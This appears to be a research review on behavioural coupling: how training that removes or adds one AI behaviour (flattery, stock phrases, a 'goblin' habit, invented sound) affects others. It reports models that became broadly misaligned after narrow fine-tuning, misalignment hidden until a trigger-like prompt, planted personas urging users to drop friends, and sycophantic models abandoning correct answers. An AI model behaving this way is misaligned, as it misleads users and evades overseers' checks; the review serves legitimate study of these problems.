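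Research suggests that this overlap makes unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, harder. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) divides data into parts to forget and parts to keep, with low, medium or high overlap in the model's internal representation. Every unlearning algorithm it tested did worse when the overlap was high. But the data changed along with the overlap, so another difference between the divisions could have been responsible.

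In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. For part of the training, articles on biology could update only a small designated group of weights, and the model sometimes had to process other articles with that group switched off. The longer a model trained this way, the more separate its representation of biology became. They then made all six models forget biology, using three standard methods that did not use any information about the designated weights.

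At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, where the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training may have changed more than the amount of shared structure. Even so, this is the best evidence that shared structure causes side effects, because the data and the removal methods were the same for every model. The evidence concerns factual knowledge in models of 254 million parameters, and flattery or movement may be organised differently.

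The unlearning methods damaged knowledge of related subjects such as medicine and chemistry more than knowledge of distant ones, partly because they had no examples of the related subjects to protect. The method in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) first removes the target while preserving less related material, then uses gradient projection to repair closely related material without bringing the target back. It needs examples of the closely related material, and some separation between that material's gradients and the target's. Wybitul and colleagues could create that separation because they trained their models from scratch, whereas a developer who edits a finished model has to work with the overlap left by its earlier training.

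## The view that earlier training has tied the behaviours together

People who remove an unwanted behaviour usually start from a finished model, and its earlier training may already have linked that behaviour to one they want to keep. On this view, the link is in the weights, so they can't find it by inspecting the preference pairs or the loss. They can see it only when training changes one behaviour and the other changes too.

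### Documents about fictitious characters

The clearest demonstration is *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which creates such links on purpose. It uses three invented characters with two behaviours each. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

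Hahm and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the combined text, as in pre-training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, such as duck-style explanations of science. To test for each behaviour, they sampled 100 answers to suitable questions and had another model judge them.

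The second behaviour never appeared after training on the documents alone or fine-tuning alone. After both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. For example, after training on the documents, a model fine-tuned only to talk like a duck urged users to let their friendships go.

The table gives further results for Qwen3.5-9B, as percentages of answers. For comparison, 49% to 93% of this model's answers in the main experiment showed the second behaviour.

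| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second behaviour, after fine-tuning on something similar to the first | 0 (cats), 9 (eagles) | 0 (AI), 10 (chemistry) | 0 (teacher), 4 (Mickey Mouse) |
| Second behaviour, when a prompt asks for the first | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| Third behaviour, linked only through the second | 100 | 71 | 64 |
| First behaviour, after fine-tuning on the second | 100 | 97 | 0 |

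The low numbers in the top row show that the second behaviour does not appear after every kind of fine-tuning. Ducky is the fairest test of this, because the instructions for the Acaciawl documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, and the Acaciawl model may just have learned that rule.

Hahm and colleagues also added documents that paired the second behaviour with a third. For Ducky, these linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document mentioned both duck-style explanations and whisky, yet training on the duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. Searching the training data for documents that contain both behaviours would not have found this link.

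A link between two behaviours does not always work in both directions. Training a model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a duck, perhaps because the sober style of the training answers worked against it.

Another test raises a problem for methods that separate behaviours by projection. Hahm and colleagues computed a vector for the first behaviour from the model's internal activations. Adding it while the model generated answers brought out the second behaviour too. After they removed the part of the vector that lay along the second behaviour's direction, the second behaviour still appeared in up to 60–80% of answers. These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, with only ten answers per setting, but they suggest that two behaviours can be linked even when their directions are perpendicular.

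Unlearning the second behaviour before the fine-tuning did prevent it from emerging. Hahm and colleagues used negative preference optimization, which in the notation of the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is an answer that shows the unwanted behaviour. Apart from the factor in front, this is DPO with a loser and no winner. Fine-tuning afterwards still taught the first behaviour (98–100% of answers), while the second stayed at zero. But this only works if the developers already know which behaviour to unlearn. Testing a model with prompts that ask for the first behaviour is a cheap way to look for candidates.

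Links between behaviours in real models are probably weaker than these, because half of the first-stage text was about one character, a far higher share than in ordinary pre-training.

### How training might select a persona

Hahm and colleagues did not test why the links form, but they designed the experiment around an idea that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out in detail. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In the form of Bayes' rule, with $z$ for a character and $y$ for a training answer to the prompt $x$,

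$$P(z\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Suppose Ducky starts with a probability of one in 1,000. Ducky gives a duck-style answer 90% of the time, and the ordinary assistant does so once in 1,000 times. After one duck-style training answer, the odds between the two characters are about even. After two, they are about 800 to one in favour of Ducky, so the model will also answer questions about friendship as Ducky. A model that was not trained on the documents does not have the Ducky character, and the most likely explanation for the training answers is an ordinary assistant with a silly voice.

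Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. A person who slips security flaws into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training examples favour a malicious persona.

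Some evidence from inside the models supports this view. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) separated the activations of four open models into features and found that misalignment training amplified those related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them almost back to normal. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

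Others doubt that a persona is needed to explain these results. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, a rate similar to some published for malicious data. The training might just have weakened the model's safeguards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the data. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once.

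Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how far personas explain a model's behaviour. The idea can suggest which behaviours might appear together, but it does not predict how often they will.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an unintended effect of this kind in a real training pipeline. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

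Nothing in the preference data explicitly trained for this. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn. Preferred answers endorsed the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%), and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was usually the rejected one.

The source of the answers turned out to matter more than their content. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the winner and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the loser. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. If one model $C$ writes every winner and another model $R$ writes every loser, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. Putting this into the exact solution behind DPO gives

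$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ideal student therefore moves towards $C$ and away from $R$ in every way the two differ, whether or not anyone wanted the change.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation among the students. With the original Qwen teachers, the student's sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the winners and losers, it was 0.6%.

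But the formula describes the model only on prompts like those in the data, and hardly any of those contained an objection from the user. Something the model learned earlier presumably connects giving in to pressure with the way a larger model answers ordinary questions. Blank and colleagues do not identify this connection.

Six alternatives to the DPO loss, including APO-zero and APO-down, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Fine-tuning on the winners alone caused less than half of DPO's increase. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect. The cause seems to be spread across many pairs, because about 75,000 drawn at random from the 125,000 that the two Qwen models wrote were enough to match the sycophancy produced by the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing winners and losers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Because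 this remedy changes the pairs, the case also supports the view that the training pairs are at fault, although nobody could have found the problem by reading them.

The test behind the 0.6% result counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly. The swapped labels may have made the student less likely to accept valid corrections as well as invalid ones.

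### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit spread through several generations of its models. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. A personality setting called Nerdy, which told the model to be a playful and wise mentor, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

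The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

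The habit then grew stronger through a feedback loop. Some playful answers that earned a high reward contained goblins, and developers used such outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The reward favoured the words directly, so this case can be explained without a persona. But it shows that a habit can persist after the training that caused it has ended. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could have found the mentions of goblins but not the reward that had encouraged them.

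OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI also instructed its coding tool to avoid mentioning creatures. OpenAI reports no measure of playfulness before or after these changes. Playfulness was the behaviour most at risk, because the same reward had encouraged it and a filter on creature words also removes good jokes about goblins. The fall in mentions of goblins after March doesn't show whether the changes preserved playfulness, since retiring the setting also removed its playful responses.

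### Inoculation prompting

If training examples cause unwanted behaviour because of what they imply about the assistant, developers can keep the examples and change what they imply. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training data an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave out that instruction when the model is in use. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the examples, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals.

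Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let the probability of the trait be $\sigma(s+b)$, where $s$ comes from the weights and $b$ from the instruction. If the trait appears in 90% of the training answers, training pushes $s+b$ towards 2.2. Suppose $s$ starts at −4, which gives the trait a probability of 1.8%. Without an instruction, $s$ has to rise to 2.2. With an instruction that adds $b=5$, $s$ has to rise only to −2.8, and the trait appears in about 6% of answers once the instruction is removed.

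The same calculation shows how an instruction could also weaken the learning of a wanted behaviour. If an instruction to flatter the user also makes answers warmer, the model will learn less warmth from the data. Tan and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4.1, where the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) sketches a theory of when an instruction can fully block an unwanted trait without blocking a wanted one at all. The instruction also has to bring out the unwanted trait, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to misbehave often failed to do this, possibly because the model refused them.

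Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each. One dataset contained only odd tastes in art and music. Because those answers were harmless, the fact that an instruction about malice still helped gives some support to the persona explanation.

However, training could also increase $b$, which would make the trait depend on the instruction without removing the trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they produce internal activations closer to those the original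 instruction produces.

Diluting the bad data with good data had a similar result. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation left less of this hidden misalignment when the model had generated its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning, but some remained.

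### Preventative steering

Preventative steering follows the same principle but uses a vector in place of the instruction. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. During fine-tuning, developers add the vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer, with a strength $c$:

$$h'=h+c\,v$$

The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights have less need to learn it. Developers remove the vector after training.

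*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three models with training data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, they were still 28–76% for sycophancy and 70–95% for hallucination. Scores on general knowledge barely changed.

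Refusals of harmful requests changed much more. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the hallucination vector reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. This improvement may partly have restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, one safety test showed slightly more harmful compliance and another slightly less. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

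A vector for one trait can also suppress the learning of another. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that the similarity between gradients, measured before training, predicts when this will happen for the traits "evil" and "sycophantic". Developers could use the same measurement to check whether a vector meant to block flattery would also block warmth.

### From strengthening to suppressing

Most of this evidence shows that strengthening one behaviour brings out another. Few experiments test whether suppressing a behaviour, as removing an artifact requires, also makes a linked behaviour disappear.

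If training worked exactly like selecting among personas, the two effects would be related. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that show the artifact. Suppose that making the model show it every time would raise the wanted behaviour by $G$ percentage points. Making the model never show the artifact would then lower the wanted behaviour by

$$L=\frac{p}{1-p}\,G$$

If $G$ is 30 points, the loss is about 3 points for an artifact in 10% of outputs and 30 points for one in half of them. By this reasoning, removing an occasional fault should cause little loss, while removing an ingrained habit could cause a large one. Real networks may not follow the formula, and the one-way link in Ducky's case suggests that they sometimes don't.

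The unlearning experiment by Hahm and colleagues suppressed one behaviour, and the model could still learn the other afterwards. But neither behaviour had appeared in the model's answers beforehand, so the experiment could not show whether an existing behaviour would survive the suppression of another.

The closest evidence for a loss comes from training that stops models from claiming to be conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, argue that such training also makes models attribute less of a mind to animals and express less religious belief. To approximate undoing the safety training, they removed the internal direction associated with refusals from three small Llama and Gemma models. The models' ratings of animal minds rose from 4.04 to 5.59 on a scale from 0 to 10, closer to the human average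 of 6.25. Their performance on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly.

This is indirect evidence, because removing a direction from a trained model does not recreate the model as it was before training. The intervention also raised the ratings for technology from 1.88, almost exactly the human average, to 3.66, so it may have made the models give higher ratings for most things.

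Kim, Street and colleagues made one before-and-after comparison, between the original Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. The angle between the directions for safety and for attributing minds to non-human things grew from 100° to 110°, while the angle between safety and reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86°. Instruction tuning teaches many things at once, so this shift may not have come from training the model to deny its own consciousness.

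## The view that outputs should be corrected during generation

Most of the methods described so far change a model's weights, which can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. On this view, developers should leave the weights alone, detect the artifact when it appears, and correct only the output that contains it. Outputs without the artifact stay the same, and anyone can switch the correction off.

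### The Antislop Sampler

Paech and colleagues built the Antislop Sampler, which also supplied the training examples for Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), to suppress stock phrases while a language model writes. After every token, the sampler checks the text against a list of banned patterns. It does nothing until a whole banned phrase has appeared. Then it returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability, and draws again:

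$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The ban strength $s$ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion and is effectively a complete ban.

Before the new draw, a filter called min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This prevents incoherent replacements, but it also lets a banned word through when nothing else fits. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. With $s=0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so a filter set at 10% discards it and the model writes "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores the phrase at that position to avoid looping.

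An overused name is easier to replace. Suppose "Elara" has a probability of 0.9 and "Nadia" has 0.03. With $s=0.4$, "Elara" drops to 0.00009, and the filter discards it.

The list can also contain sentence patterns, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which some models write about six times as often as people do. The sampler removed this pattern completely from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

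### Token banning

A simpler method, token banning, blocks the first token of each banned phrase throughout the text. If the model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". The sampler avoids this because it acts only after the whole phrase has appeared.

Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning on Gemma-3-12B, using the same writing test as for FTPO. The sampler removed every banned pattern, and the stories scored slightly above the unmodified model's 67.8 out of 100. Token banning with a list of 8,000 patterns lowered the score to 28 and made the stories repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

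A language model assigned these grades, which cover only creative writing. The complete suppression also presumably required banning the phrases outright, which would spoil the essay on tapestries. At $s=0.4$, which Paech and colleagues consider the best balance, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

The main drawback is slower generation, because each correction discards text the model has already written. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns, which makes generation take about three times as long on the same hardware, and by 96% with 8,000, which makes it take about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, because few applications need such long lists and their own software could be more efficient. They recommend FTPO where speed matters.

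A model also still tends to write the same kind of prose after a phrase is banned. The settings file for Paech and colleagues' software sets it to search for overused phrases a second time, with the first list banned, to catch new ones. They also cite earlier work in which models got round a ban with small spelling changes or closely related words.

### A comparison on the game of Taboo

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, compared similar methods on the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using forbidden words. They took 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two open models for descriptions of up to 30 words. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules and, in brackets, the percentage that gave away the target word.

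| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20B, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 (1.5) | 24.7 (12.9) | 34.0 (4.1) |
| Instruction to avoid the words | 91.2 (1.5) | 72.2 (3.1) | 97.4 (2.1) |
| Token banning | 98.5 (1.5) | 82.5 (17.5) | 92.3 (7.7) |
| Backtracking | 96.4 (3.6) | 82.0 (17.5) | 87.1 (12.4) |

Token banning did about as well as backtracking here, probably because the lists were short. It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, less than 0.2% of Gemma's vocabulary. But one card's list contained the exclamation "per la miseria", and banning the common words "per" and "la", along with everything that resembled them, blocked 2,171 tokens.

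Both constraint methods eliminated the forbidden words almost completely, but gpt-oss-20B revealed the target more often under them than when it was only given instructions. No prompt told it to avoid the target, so with its other likely words blocked, it may have used the most obvious word left. About 6% of the constrained descriptions also drifted into another language, while the instructed ones stayed in Italian.

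People still guessed the target more often from the constrained descriptions (38%) than from the instructed ones (23%), but only eight people took part, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes a model too cautious, whereas a block forces it to find a precise paraphrase.

### Invented speech and music

A program can find a banned phrase by matching text, but most artifacts need a detector that can be wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Insertion Hallucination in Video-to-Audio Generation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that add sound to silent video. These models sometimes invent speech or music with no visible source, such as a melody over a scene of someone sanding. Chen and colleagues blame the training data. About half the clips in VGGSound, a widely used collection, contain off-screen sounds, mostly speech or music.

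Their method, HALCON, first generates a soundtrack as usual. A detector then marks the intervals $\mathcal H$ that contain speech or music. Within those intervals, HALCON replaces the visual features $f_v(t)$, the network's description of the video at time $t$:

$$f'_v(t)=\begin{cases}\varnothing_v & \text{if } t \text{ lies in } \mathcal H\\ f_v(t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The replacement $\varnothing_v$ is an input that the model learned during its original training to treat as "no vision". Finally, the model regenerates the whole soundtrack from the altered features. Chen and colleagues reason that models default to speech and music when the picture is ambiguous, and that removing the misleading features therefore makes the models rely on the surrounding context.

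HALCON was tested on two models and three collections of clips. Each cell gives the figure before and after correction. DeSync measures the timing error between sound and picture, so lower is better.

| Clips | Model | Clips with false sound, % | False sound, % of running time | DeSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling-Audio-Eval | MMAudio | 12.9 → 6.1 | 4.6 → 2.5 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Kling-Audio-Eval | ThinkSound | 24.3 → 9.2 | 14.7 → 5.2 | 0.74 → 0.71 |
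| VGGSound | MMAudio | 16.3 → 8.9 | 6.1 → 5.5 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| VGGSound | ThinkSound | 13.0 → 6.3 | 5.2 → 3.9 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| AVE | MMAudio | 13.0 → 6.1 | 3.1 → 1.8 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| AVE | ThinkSound | 19.1 → 10.2 | 7.4 → 3.0 | 0.72 → 0.72 |

Correction reduced the share of clips with false sound by 45–62% and the total duration of false sound by 10–65%. Duration fell least for MMAudio on VGGSound, where false sound filled about 37% of each affected clip before correction and 62% of each clip still affected afterwards.

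Average synchronisation hardly changed, but it would have changed little even if correction had damaged the affected clips, because the detector found nothing to correct in at least three quarters of all clips. If correction had raised DeSync by 0.1 in every affected MMAudio clip from Kling-Audio-Eval, the average would have risen by only 0.013.

The detector combines three audio classifiers and marks an interval when at least two agree. When checked against human labels for more than 900 clips, it found about 74% of the false sound by duration, and about 85% of what it marked was false. The same detector appears to both choose the intervals and score the results. If so, the scores leave out any false sound it misses. Replacing features at randomly chosen intervals also reduced false sound, though by a smaller amount and less consistently, so part of the improvement comes from disturbing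 the input, regardless of which intervals are chosen.

The detector also marked speech or music in 15.3% of the real soundtracks in AVE, more than in either model's corrected output. Real recordings often include a narrator or a radio in another room. Chen and colleagues think a model should first learn to produce faithful sound for what is visible, while other researchers train models to add plausible off-screen sounds. For those researchers, HALCON would remove a desirable behaviour along with the artifact. The evaluation also excluded clips whose labels indicated speech or music, so a practical version would need to recognise such clips.

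HALCON uses much less compute than the sampler with a long list. It generates each soundtrack twice, but the first version can be rough because the detector still works on low-quality audio.

### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest correction is a sentence in the model's instructions, which needs no detector and adds almost no time. OpenAI used one to keep Codex, its coding tool, from habitually mentioning goblins. The instruction forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

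OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so users who like the goblins can restore them, a choice that retraining does not offer. But the ban is broader than the habit. It covers all animals, so it may also remove a helpful comparison with a beehive. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the ban works.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that such instructions are unreliable. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

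This is a harsh test, because the forbidden word was the right answer, whereas a coding assistant rarely needs to mention goblins. But the results for unlikely words are also discouraging. In 942 of those 1,004 prompts, the model's most likely answer avoided the word, and the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02. In the other 62, the instruction raised the probability by an average of 0.41, so it slightly increased the word's average probability over all 1,004 prompts.

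Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a similar rebound in most of the nine open models they tested in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, especially when text on a related subject followed the instruction. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that followed the Taboo instruction 97% of the time when it could reason first, showed little or no rebound. Larger reasoning models may therefore handle such instructions much better than Rana's results suggest. An instruction can also name a behaviour to keep, such as warmth, which a list of banned phrases can't do.

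### Faults without a fixed form

A program can't find deformed limbs by matching fixed wording, so it would need a visual detector to correct them. Even a perfect detector could reduce movement, depending on how the program replaces faulty clips. In the invented collection described earlier, half the clips are dynamic, and 60% of the dynamic clips and 10% of the calm ones have a fault. Suppose the program discards every faulty clip and starts again from new noise. Of every 100 first attempts, 20 dynamic clips and 45 calm ones pass, so the share of dynamic clips falls from 50% to about 31% in what users receive, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

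The program could avoid this by keeping the early denoising steps, which set the overall motion, and repeating only the later ones. A dynamic clip would then stay dynamic on every attempt. If a given clip's chance of a fault were the same on each attempt, dynamic clips would need 2.5 attempts on average and calm ones 1.1. The Antislop Sampler similarly keeps everything before the banned phrase.

Flattery is harder to correct this way. A program can easily find "You're absolutely right", but banning the phrase would also block it when the user is right, and the model could still flatter in other words. A better detector would have to determine whether the user's claim is true, and Shapira and colleagues expect the same difficulty with their penalty on sycophancy.

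All these corrections also leave the unwanted tendency in the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct every output, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the correction.

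## Whether the desirable behaviour has to be lost

Suppose a developer trains a model not to flatter and finds that it has also become cold. It may be that more honesty means less warmth, in which case the developer can only choose how much of each to give up. Or the training may have penalised something broader than flattery, in which case the developer can keep the warmth by penalising only flattery.

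*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) argues for a narrower definition of sycophancy. A reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a wish for praise, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Sympathy that doesn't distort the facts is not sycophantic under this definition, nor is changing an answer in response to new evidence, so a single reply can be both warm and honest. But a definition can't show that a network is able to learn the distinction.

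### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

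The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals on all four subjects, by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), the gap was 11 points. About 7 of those points appear even when the user states no belief, so only about 4 reflect extra agreement. A sad remark from the user also widened the gap, to 11.9 points.

If the rewriting preserved the facts, nothing in the training data taught the models to make mistakes, and the errors are a case of behavioural coupling. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the coupling arises because warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, or because human raters had earlier rewarded warmth over correctness. But they compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed replies in which the rewriting softened the facts.

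Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the text. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct and unemotional. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above those of the originals to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the tension is real, although they don't claim that every way of making a model warmer would cause it. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher), had this control for only two models.

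Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of three versions. One version kept the original replies, another made every reply warm, and the third adapted the tone to the subject. Both studies used the same sources for trivia, misconceptions and medicine. Averaged over those subjects and the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies, 5.9 with warm ones and 5.8 with adapted ones.

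Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. Their control supports this for their own models, but it doesn't explain why cold training did so little harm in the earlier study. Model size may be part of the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, and only the smaller Llama-8b lost general knowledge after their warm training. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text and found little damage on most standard benchmarks. Training the larger models on the untouched replies would help to explain the difference.

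The adapted tone did help with honesty under pressure. Shi and colleagues compared adapted replies with uniformly warm ones across two datasets and three models. They used MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives otherwise. The adapted version scored higher in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points.

In the large dataset, the extra honesty came with a loss of empathy, as the models with an adapted tone scored below their starting point on counselling questions. In a smaller dataset, which Shi and colleagues built to match the skills under test, the two versions had similar empathy scores, so the extra honesty came with almost no loss of empathy. However, that dataset came from training data close to the tests, which makes good results easier to obtain. When they used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly, in a single run on one model, honesty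 and factual recall both declined.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure how often a model gives in to pressure and, separately, how often it corrects itself when it receives evidence. After a right answer, the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model receives a note with evidence for the right one. The rates of yielding and updating are

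$$R_{\text{yield}}=\frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{right first answers}},\qquad R_{\text{update}}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones, averaged over four datasets. Ma and colleagues then trained this and three other small models with DPO. In the anti-pressure version, the preferred response kept a right answer when the user objected. The joint version added pairs in which the preferred response changed a wrong answer when given evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

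| Questions | Yielding, anti-pressure | Updating, anti-pressure | Yielding, joint | Updating, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known people and works | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

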